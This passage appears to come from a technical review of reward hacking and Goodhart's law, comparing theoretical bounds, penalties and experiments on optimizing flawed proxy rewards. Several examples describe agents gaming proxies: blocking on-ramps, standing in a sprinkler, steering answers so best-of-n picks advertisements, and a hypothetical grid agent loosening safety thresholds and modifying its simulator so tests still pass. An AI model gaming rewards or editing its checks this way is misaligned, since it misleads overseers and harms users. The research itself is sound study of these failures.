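A correlation pooled over many prompts is almost useless for this purpose if most of the variation is between prompts. Let U be the proxy reward and V the true reward. Suppose two thirds of prompts have one answer with U = 1 and V = 1 and another with U = 0 and V = −1, and the reference policy gives each equally often. The other third have only one possible answer, with U = −1 and V = 0. Over all answers the correlation is 0.5. A policy that always picks the better answer raises the average true reward by two thirds of a point, but the 2024 bound guarantees only that it falls by no more than 0.6 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that, for any r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive.

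The policy cannot choose its prompts, but differences between them increase σ_U, which makes every gain the policy can achieve small when measured in standard deviations. Within a prompt of the first kind, the correlation is 1 and the bound correctly guarantees the whole gain. Pooling can also hide a reversal, as in the earlier example with a pooled correlation of 0.98. The pooled bound is still true there, but it is negative for every policy that moves away from the reference. Developers who want a usable guarantee therefore need a positive correlation among the answers to each prompt.

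### Visited states and action probabilities

When a task has many steps, it also matters which distributions we compare. A KL penalty normally compares the probabilities of actions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Their theorem holds for the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. They also proved that a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, can't give the same guarantee. For any such penalty and any r, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalized proxy reward but has a lower true reward than the reference.

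In their construction, an agent in a good state has a small chance at each step of moving to a bad state, where it then stays. The proxy wrongly gives the bad state a higher reward, but it is accurate on enough other states to have correlation r overall. Suppose the chance of moving is 1% under the reference policy and 2% under the new one, and each step counts for 1% less than the step before. The two policies' action probabilities in the good state differ by only about 0.004 nats, but the new policy spends a third less of its weighted time in the good state and a third more in the bad one. If the chance of moving is smaller and the horizon correspondingly longer, the difference in action probabilities shrinks towards zero while the shift in time spent stays about a third.

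Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that the two kinds of distance are equal for a language model that writes one answer to one prompt. They expect the two to differ when developers train models over multi-turn conversations or with tools.

### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, each with a known true reward and a reference policy under which the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated.

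- In *traffic control*, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. Without a penalty, the cars block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moves faster.
- In *pandemic mitigation*, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In *glucose monitoring*, the policy gives insulin to simulated patients, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of their health.
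- In the *language model* task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one supplies the true reward.
- In a *gridworld*, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
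|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
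| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell far below the reference policy's in every environment. Penalties on action probabilities gave almost no improvement over the reference in the pandemic and glucose tasks, while penalties on visited states and actions improved on it wherever the researchers tried them. The advantage of chi-squared over KL was less consistent. KL did better in the pandemic task, and in the language model task the difference of 0.13 was smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The best pandemic result closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward, so a policy can safely improve on the reference and still be far from the best achievable.

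These figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward in each environment, which the researchers found by trying a range of strengths instead of relying on the theorem's suggested value of σ_U·√(1 − r²). The experiments therefore show that a good strength exists, but developers who can't measure the true reward would need another way to find it. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which would make a bad guess less harmful.

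Liu and colleagues argued that this selection is infeasible in practice. They also found that the original method trained its *discriminator* too little. This separate network estimates how much more often the new policy visits a state than the reference does, and the method needs it because nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in large environments. The resulting policies still visited states that the reference never reached, where a correlation measured on the reference implies nothing. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced those visits and improved the worst-case reward.

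Liu and colleagues' own method optimizes the 2026 bound. They report a higher worst-case reward than the original method and a similar true reward, but their worst-case figures leave out trajectories that reach states the reference policy never visited. The method also needs a value of r, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They picked the value that gave the best worst-case reward, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Choosing r this way avoids using the true reward, but the worst case is calculated from the assumed r, so a good worst-case reward isn't evidence that the assumed r is right.

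A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many strange worst cases. Its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features that the researchers had left out of training.

### Squared error and coverage

Huang and colleagues start from the reward model's average squared error under the reference policy, ε² = E₀[X²], and aim for the strongest guarantee, that the result is close to the best achievable. They measure regret against a better policy whose coverage coefficient C is one plus its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy.

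They first proved a limit on every method that samples from the reference policy and sees only proxy rewards and probabilities. For any coverage of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there are true and proxy rewards for which the regret is at least

¼·√(C·ε²).

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, this is 0.25. To see where the product comes from, suppose the better policy writes only outputs from a set that the reference produces 1% of the time, in the same proportions as the reference. Its coverage coefficient is then 100. If the proxy is off by one point on that set and exact everywhere else, its average squared error under the reference is only 0.01, but it is wrong about everything the better policy would write.

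For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues bounded the regret by two terms, up to constant factors. The first is proportional to C/n, apart from a logarithm, and shrinks as n grows because more draws make it more likely that the candidates include a good answer. The second is √(n·ε²), which grows with n because more draws also bring in more outputs that the proxy overrates. Choosing n to balance the two terms gives a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), and they proved that in some cases no choice of n does better. The ideal regret is proportional to ε, so a reward model whose typical error is 1,000 times smaller would reduce the ideal regret 1,000-fold but the best-of-n regret only 100-fold.

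Best-of-n does worse because n determines both how many answers the method searches and how strongly it favours the highest scores. Best-of-n comes close to the ideal if the better policy never makes any single output much more likely than the reference does, which is the same kind of limit that a quantilizer satisfies.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two functions. It aims for the policy

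π(y) = π₀(y)·max(0, (U(y) − λ)/β),

which is the optimum under a chi-squared penalty, with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Outputs that score below λ get no probability, and above it the weight grows in a straight line instead of exponentially. The algorithm draws a batch of outputs to estimate λ. It then goes through candidates one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. With β = √(ε²/C), its regret is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), which matches the lower bound apart from the constant. Drawing more outputs never pushes the guarantee below this level, although actual performance can decline if it starts out better than the guarantee.

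In world A, the rare answers have an error of 7, so ε² is 49 × 0.001 = 0.049. A policy that always gives a good answer has a coverage coefficient of about 10, so the formula gives a β of about 0.07. The algorithm's target policy then has an average true reward of 0.85, compared with peaks of 0.78 for best-of-n and 0.27 for the KL-penalized optimum. A much smaller β would again favour the rare answers.

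Huang and colleagues used four reward models to compare the pessimistic algorithm with best-of-8,192 on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions of the MMLU exam. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, with the pessimistic algorithm first and best-of-n second.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
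|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic algorithm did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that right-or-wrong grading suits best-of-n. Under such grading, the best policy writes the correct answers in their usual proportions, and best-of-n comes close to that ideal. As in the five environments, the researchers reported results for the best β, so they again used ground truth to set the strength of the penalty.

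### Where the correlation, error and coverage would come from

Developers could estimate r and ε² from labels on the reference policy's outputs, but both can depend on outputs too rare to appear in the sample. In world A, the rare type accounts for all of ε² and lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.77. As before, a sample of 500 labels will probably miss this type. The estimates are then r = 1 and ε² = 0, so under the correlation bounds the entire proxy gain counts as true gain at every n. The recommended β becomes zero, and the pessimistic algorithm returns only rare answers. A quantilizer has the same weakness, because the reference policy's average cost can also come mostly from events that the sample misses.

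Developers can use output probabilities to estimate how far the optimized policy diverges from the reference, and for best-of-n this divergence has a known upper bound. The coverage of the best achievable policy is harder to estimate because it depends on which outputs are truly good, which developers don't know. If people or programs can check answers, and a fraction p of the reference's answers to a prompt are correct, then a policy that writes only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference, has a coverage coefficient of 1/p. Estimating p requires ground truth for that prompt.

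A cautious developer could replace the estimates with upper limits. If 500 random labels all match the proxy exactly, we can be 95% confident that the proxy is wrong on at most 0.6% of reference outputs. To turn this into a limit on ε², we also need to know how large an error can be. If no error exceeds 7 points, ε² is at most about 0.29. For the scores in the three-type example, that is too large to guarantee a gain at any n. The developer would need about 1,600 labels without an error before even the lightest optimization was certain to help.

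## The view that a limit on the size or direction of the error is enough

If developers knew that no reward error was larger than some number c, they would know that the gain in true reward could fall short of the gain in proxy reward by at most a fixed amount, however strong the optimization. They would not need to know how the errors are distributed or how far the policy has moved from the reference. A limit on the *direction* of the error, meaning the angle between the proxy and the true reward, gives a different guarantee, which developers can use to decide when to stop optimizing.

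### The uniform error bound

Suppose that |U(y) − V(y)| ≤ c for every output y that any policy under consideration can write. Let Ū(π) and V̄(π) be a policy's average proxy reward and average true reward. Then

V̄(π) − V̄(π₀) ≥ (Ū(π) − c) − (Ū(π₀) + c),

so the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus 2c. If π_U has the highest average proxy reward and π_V has the highest average true reward, then

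V̄(π_U) ≥ Ū(π_U) − c ≥ Ū(π_V) − c ≥ V̄(π_V) − 2c,

so the proxy's optimum is within 2c of the best achievable.

An example in *Dual-Frontier* (2026), which studies agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, shows that the 2c limit on the loss cannot be lowered. Two actions have true rewards of 2c and 0, and the proxy gives both a reward of c, so the optimizer may pick the worse action and lose exactly 2c. When a task gives a reward at every step, the errors add up. With 100 steps and an error of up to 0.1 on each, c is 10 for the whole task.

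Under this bound, the true reward can still rise and then fall, but never more than 2c below its earlier peak.

Because a constant error is harmless, we can replace 2c with M, the gap between the largest and smallest error on the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models trained on numerical ratings that contain a different constant offset for each prompt. When the reward model comes from a finite list of candidates, training on differences between ratings for the same prompt removes the offsets from the paper's error bound, while training on the raw ratings does not.

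For small movements, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a tighter limit on the change in average error, M·√(KL/2), which is the earlier sub-Gaussian bound applied to X instead of V. This limit is half of M at 0.5 nats and no better than M beyond 2 nats. In world A, M is 7 and the proxy can gain at most 1.9 points, so the uniform bound never guarantees a gain.

### Why a small average error is not enough

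Training a reward model keeps its average error small, which is a much weaker property. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that low training error does not guarantee low regret. A short calculation shows why, and what a KL penalty changes.

Let ε be the average of |X| under the reference policy. As with a quantilizer, a policy that makes no output more than k times as likely as the reference policy does has an average error of at most k·ε. For the KL-penalized optimum, k is at most exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest scores on the prompt. With R = 5, this limit on k is about 148 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.5.

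The exponential factor reflects a real danger. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in 22,000 times, with a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −5, and all other answers have a proxy reward and a true reward of 0. The average error is 0.00045. At β = 1, the optimal KL-penalized policy gives the bad answer less than 1% of the time, but at β = 0.5 it does so half the time, and its average true reward is −2.5. With a penalty, a low average error therefore limits the loss only if it is exponentially small in 1/β. Without a penalty, no average error above zero is small enough to rule out a large loss. The lower bound on regret from Huang and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion.

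### Policies as points and rewards as directions

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) limited the direction of the error instead of its size. They studied agents that move among finitely many states, and described each policy by its visit frequencies, called its occupancy measure. A policy's average reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward. We can therefore picture a policy as a point and a reward as a direction. The possible points fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomize.

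Let θ be the angle between the directions of the proxy and true rewards, after removing any component that is the same for every policy. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Suppose an optimizer starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it moves straight along the proxy's direction, and if θ is below 90°, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it must turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. With each turn, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path.

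Their rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in average proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖U‖,

where ‖U‖ is the length of the proxy's direction vector. To see why, let φ be the angle between the step and the proxy's direction, so that the left-hand side is cos φ · ‖U‖. A true reward at an angle θ from the proxy can be as much as φ + θ away from the step. The step lowers that true reward if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Before the stopping point, no step can lower any true reward within θ of the proxy.

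For a single prompt, the point is the list of answer probabilities. Take the earlier example with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, which are about 25° apart, and start with equal probabilities. The path first moves probability from the worst answer to the best until the worst has none left. It then moves probability from the middle answer to the best, in a direction 60° from the proxy's. Developers who know that θ is at most 30° can continue to the end, but those who know only that it is at most 35° have to stop at the turn, with an average true reward of 7 instead of 10. They are right to stop, because the true rewards could instead be 0, 10 and 9.5, which are about 33° from the proxy, and then the
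second move would lower the average true reward.

### What early stopping costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds, random environments and branching trees, with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair in different proportions to get ten proxies at a range of angles from the true reward. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. With early stopping, it never fell, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

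A commenter on the LessWrong post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, who had not yet read the paper, called uniformly random rewards "an extremely dubious assumption", because random directions in high dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The objection is a good reason not to read 19.3% as the frequency of the problem in practice, but the stopping rule does not depend on how the rewards arise.

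The rule depends on the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or measure it with an expensive source of ground truth such as expert judgement. If the true angle is larger than the assumed limit, the rule may give no protection in the worst case. Overestimating the angle is safe but makes the optimizer stop earlier. The rule also requires estimates of occupancy measures.

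### Errors that do no harm, or help

The uniform bound and the angle both treat any departure from the true reward as a cost. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examined how errors affect *policy gradient* training, the standard family of reinforcement learning methods for language models. It repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that raises the average proxy reward fastest. Their theory covers a single prompt, a simplified model and exact gradients. In its simplest case, each output has its own adjustable score inside the model, called a logit, which changes at the rate

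π(y)·(U(y) − E_π[U]).

Policy gradient responds slowly to rare outputs because its rate includes the factor π(y), which the corresponding rate for the KL-penalized optimum lacks. If each type in world A is a single answer, policy gradient initially raises the good answer's logit about 47 times as fast as the rare answer's, even though the rare answer has a higher proxy reward.

Shang and colleagues identify two kinds of harmless error. An output whose proxy reward is below the reference policy's average usually loses probability, so the exact size of its error hardly matters unless the output is one of the best. Errors on improbable outputs also have little effect, though their theorem guarantees this only for limited training, and those outputs must be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts.

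A proxy error can help training when it gives a low reward to a common, mediocre output. In one simulation, the best of five outputs had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the other three had −1. The initial policy gave the mediocre output half the time and the best one between 5% and 15% of the time. When trained on the true reward, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there. When trained on a proxy that scored the mediocre output at −1, it moved directly to the best one. The error sped up training, but its size was 1.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a uniform bound that allowed it would be useless.

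The theorem behind this shows that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough, but the relative speed-up it guarantees is modest. If p is the initial probability of the best output, escaping the mediocre one takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), and the direct route takes at most on the order of 1/p. The guaranteed ratio grows like p^(−1/13), so p must shrink by a factor of 10¹³ for it to grow tenfold.

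The same mechanism makes partial credit risky. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. When only fully correct answers were rewarded in that setting, the model learned both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

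They also trained four language models against 13 reward models, using a separate gold reward model to measure the true reward. One proxy, internlm2-1_8b-reward, agreed with the gold model on 82.8% of answer pairs, the sixth-highest rate among the 13. The table shows the average change in gold reward after training.

| Language model | internlm2-1_8b-reward | The other 12 reward models |
|---|---|---|
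| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.220 | 0.238 to 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | 0.348 to 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.281 | 0.212 to 0.275 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | 2.011 to 2.257 |

The same proxy was the best of the 13 for one language model but very bad for two others. A GPT judge preferred the Llama-3.2-1B trained on it to the original model only 0.9% of the time.

Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to exclude misrankings among answers that score below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4. It also didn't predict the failure on Llama-3.2-1B, where internlm2-1_8b-reward scored 85.0%, in the middle of the range.

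### The largest gap a method can reach

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares three ways of optimizing a proxy: training the model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. For each method, it considers the largest gap Ū(π) − V̄(π) among the policies the method can produce within a given budget. If one method can produce every policy that another can, its largest gap is at least as large as the other's. If developers know a function that bounds the gap at each KL divergence, they can bound a method's largest gap using the greatest divergence it can reach.

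A method that moves farther can be less exploitable. In an example with three outputs, one set of policies reaches a divergence of 0.280 nats with a largest gap of 0.33, while another reaches 0.013 nats with a largest gap of 0.40. The second set moves towards the output that the proxy overrates.

The paper's main illustration is a calculation with five outputs and no language model. The KL-penalized optimum represents weight training, best-of-n represents selection, and a family of policies with one adjustable parameter represents prompting. Proxy 1 overrates two rare, poor outputs. Proxy 2 overrates a worthless output that the reference policy produces half the time. The reference policy's true reward is 0.31. The table follows from the stated probabilities and rewards.

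| Method | Proxy 1: peak true reward | Proxy 1: final true reward | Proxy 2: final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (λ = 20) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection (n = 4,096) | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting (largest budget) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Both proxies have a largest error of 0.9, so they have the same uniform bound. Moderate optimization of proxy 1 doubles the true reward, but any optimization of proxy 2 lowers it. Restricting optimization to the prompting family avoids most of the damage from proxy 1 but doesn't protect against proxy 2, whose error is already common under the reference. These distributions are invented, and real prompts may not behave like a one-parameter family. The paper does cite a production case in which a rewritten prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system didn't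 identify defects more precisely.

### Certifying a limit over all possible text

Theoretical papers usually assume a limit on the error. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), for example, assumes that a weighted average of the squared error is finite. It also points out that a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many outputs. A largest error therefore exists, but nobody could find it by checking every output, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives more than 10²³⁴⁹ possible answers of 500 tokens.

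Developers can force a limit by restricting the scale. If U and V both lie between 0 and 1, no error exceeds 1, but the proxy's gain is also at most 1, so it can never exceed 2c, which is 2. Mathematical analysis of the reward model might give a limit on its scores, but the error also depends on V, which has no formula. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* treats validating a useful limit for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem.

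It is easier to refute a proposed limit with labels than to establish one. Whenever the proxy prefers the worse of two answers, its errors on them differ by more than their true rewards do, so M must exceed the difference in true reward. The 13 reward models that Shang and colleagues tested misranked between 14% and 22% of ordinary answer pairs. On prompts with a misranked pair, no valid uniform bound could be tight enough to guarantee choosing the better answer of the pair, although it might still guarantee a gain from moving to a far better one. Labelling every answer in a fixed pool would establish a limit for that pool, but the developers would then know the true rewards and not need the proxy.

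The angle is even harder to use. For a single prompt, cos θ is the correlation between U and V over all possible outputs, weighted equally. Nearly all strings of 500 tokens are gibberish, so the angle would reflect almost nothing about readable answers. The chi-squared bounds avoid this problem because they weight outputs by the reference policy's probabilities.

The stopping rule would also be far too strict. To permit a move from one answer to another that scores one standard deviation higher, the rule requires sin θ to be at most 1/√(2N), where N is the number of possible answers. For 1,000 candidate answers, θ must be below about 1.3°, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99975. If the candidates are all possible 500-token answers, θ must be below about 10⁻¹¹⁷⁵ radians.

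## The view that strong optimization seeks out the worst errors

The assumptions so far describe a proxy's errors over some collection of outputs, usually the reference policy's. Critics reply that an optimizer searches for outputs with high proxy rewards rather than drawing at random from such a collection. An output can have a high proxy reward because it is good or because the proxy badly overrates it, but any reward higher than the best answer deserves must be partly error. If no answer to a prompt deserves more than 10, an answer that scores 15 is overrated by at least 5, and one that scores 20 by at least 10. On this view, the correlation or average error on ordinary outputs hardly matters, because a strong enough search finds the outputs on which the proxy is most wrong.

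An output with a large positive error can still be good, since an answer that scores 15 might deserve a 10. So the critics also need a reason to expect the most overrated outputs to be bad. They have offered two: the things people value compete for limited resources, and a capable optimizer can manipulate whatever assigns the score.

### Attributes that compete for one resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized the first reason in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the true reward depends on several attributes of the world, and the proxy counts only some of them. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can all be at once.

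Suppose two attributes, a and b, share a budget of 10. The true reward is √a + √b, and the proxy is a alone. The optimizer starts at (1, 9) and moves resources from b to a.

| a (proxy reward) | b | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first, a is scarce and each extra unit of it is worth more than the unit of b it replaces. After (5, 5) the opposite holds, but the proxy keeps rising. The error grows because the optimizer takes resources from the attribute the proxy omits, and it has no random component here.

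The loss in this example is limited because b cannot fall below 0. Suppose b can go negative, as a bank balance can, and each unit below 0 reduces the true reward by one point. If the lowest possible value of b is −10, the optimizer ends at (20, −10), with a true reward of −5.5. If it is −90, the optimizer ends at (100, −90), with a true reward of −80.

The main theorem generalizes this. It assumes that the true reward and the amount of resource used are both continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The proxy is continuous, strictly increasing in the attributes it counts, and omits at least one. The optimizer eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest attainable value. The theorem then has two conditions:

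- For every level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true reward of at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

Under these conditions, full optimization lowers the true reward to u or below, however low u is, though how low the minimum must be depends on u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the guarantee fails without compactness. For example, if the true reward were a + b, moving resources between a and b would never change it, and the set of states with a true reward of 10 would be unbounded.

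Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a true reward of 16. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, the system ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), with a true reward of 14.1. The loss is limited because the theorem's assumptions fail for negative values, where increasing an attribute reduces the sum of squares.

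### Goals that do not compete

Real goals do not always compete in this way. Someone who stops sleeping on the floor and moves to a bed is better off in every respect, and a negotiated peace can benefit both sides. The model allows such gains if the starting point wastes resources, and then even full optimization can be worthwhile. For example, starting from (1, 4) with the same budget of 10, it raises the true reward from 3 to 3.16. But once the waste is gone, increasing one attribute further requires reducing another.

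Some goals also depend on each other. If a program can pass a thorough set of tests only by being correct, an optimizer cannot give up correctness to pass more tests. Resource use is then not strictly increasing in every attribute, so the theorem does not apply. How far it applies to language models depends on the proxy. In an answer of limited length, more reassurance leaves less room for information. Clear explanation and factual accuracy, however, often improve together, at least until the easy improvements are gone.

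### Leaving the valid range and manipulating the judge

Extremal and adversarial Goodhart both lead to bad outputs with high scores, but they undermine the assumptions in different ways. In the extremal case, optimization pushes the policy outside the range where U tracked V. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes two ways this can happen. First, the proxy may be a simplification that was accurate only in the range of the data. Suppose the true reward is x − 0.1x² for some feature x, and x is between 0 and 1 in every training example. A reward model that learns U = x is never off by more than 0.1 on those examples, but the true reward peaks at x = 5 and falls back to zero at x = 10. Second, the system may enter a different regime, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure and the readings become too low.

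*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Measurements of the correlation or average error on reference outputs can be accurate but irrelevant at x = 10. But each output's error stays the same as the policy moves, so limiting how far it moves can still help.

In the adversarial case, the relationship between X and V depends on the optimizer. Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model in which an agent knows which metric the designers will use and chooses its outputs accordingly. In a numerical version, half of all answers are polished, which adds 1 to their error, and the rest are plain, which subtracts 1. Independently, half contain an advertisement, which lowers the true reward from 0 to −0.5. Best-of-n works well on these answers because the highest-scoring ones are polished and have no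 advertisement.

Now suppose an agent wants its advertisements to reach users. It writes only polished answers with an advertisement and plain answers without one. Half of the answers still contain an advertisement and half are still polished, so the average true reward and the average error are the same as before. But best-of-n now picks a polished answer, which always has an advertisement, and the true reward falls from −0.25 to −0.5. The agent has removed the independence between error and true reward that held under the reference policy. A more capable agent might also change the scoring process, for instance by editing the tests that grade its code.

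### The dispute over independent noise

Kwa and colleagues found that strong optimization succeeds when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. A reviewer of an early version objected that nobody should expect such independence. An expert who reads a research proposal can usually judge how good it is, but if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's rating no longer tracks its quality in the usual way. The resulting error would be very different from independent random noise.

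Another commenter objected to the word "catastrophic" because the true reward in the theorem only returns to its starting level. The researchers replied that they had assumed error and true reward were independent because they set out to model only regressional Goodhart. They thought extremal Goodhart was more important overall, but earlier work had already formalized it, and they knew of no simple assumption about dependence that would capture it. They found it more interesting that optimization could fail even with independence.

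This is a good defence of the theorem about heavy tails, because that theorem shows that optimization can fail even in a favourable setting. It is a weaker defence of the theorem about light tails, because developers might cite that theorem as reassurance, and it offers none if a capable model can manipulate the judge.

One argument for treating independence as a rough approximation is that a trick such as getting a rater to type a huge number has little effect on the quality of the rest of the answer. If so, manipulation would return the true reward to about its starting level instead of pushing it below that level. This seems plausible when the trick takes no space or effort away from the answer. When it does, more manipulation leaves less room for quality, as in the model with a shared budget.

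### How much information a safe proxy would need

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a broader version of the critics' case. It considers a designer who fixes a proxy in advance and an agent that then learns how its environment works and maximizes that proxy. In one hypothetical example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid, and its proxy is based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers can correct any failure they have thought of, but there are too many possible failures to list.

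Their theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

(1/p) · KL(v‖w).

Here v is the average true reward that the designer requires, and w is close to what an agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary reward. KL(v‖w) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and w. p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If v is 0.5, w is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits. An annotator's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least about 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the realistic requirement to be far larger, because an outcome is an entire future history and even one safe outcome might take terabytes to specify.

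The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but reward models are useful because they generalize from some outputs to others. An extension lets the agent generalize perfectly within known groups of outcomes, with p now referring to the easiest group to reach. The paper argues that p could remain tiny, assuming that outcomes in the same group are attainable in the same environments. But if a broad group, such as "the grid keeps running as it does now", were attainable half the time, the minimum would drop to about 8 bits. The theorem therefore supports the critics only if safe outcomes are hard to describe in general terms.

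### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early experimental study, tested whether more capable agents do more damage when they optimize a flawed proxy. It used nine proxies in four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. The experiments mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the environment. As networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four of those cases.

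One abrupt fall occurred in a traffic task like the one described earlier, where the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge from the ramp, which slowed the highway slightly, but networks above a certain size blocked the ramp completely. A trend fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

Greater capability took other forms too. In the traffic environment, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. It was not among the five failures, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, so they also earned more game points, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

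A positive correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation early in training and at the end, and it was negative in only one case, the merging task with average speed as the proxy. The chi-squared guarantee from correlation is consistent with these results because it also requires the policy to stay close to the one on which the correlation was measured. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported performed near or below chance on at least one of five tasks.

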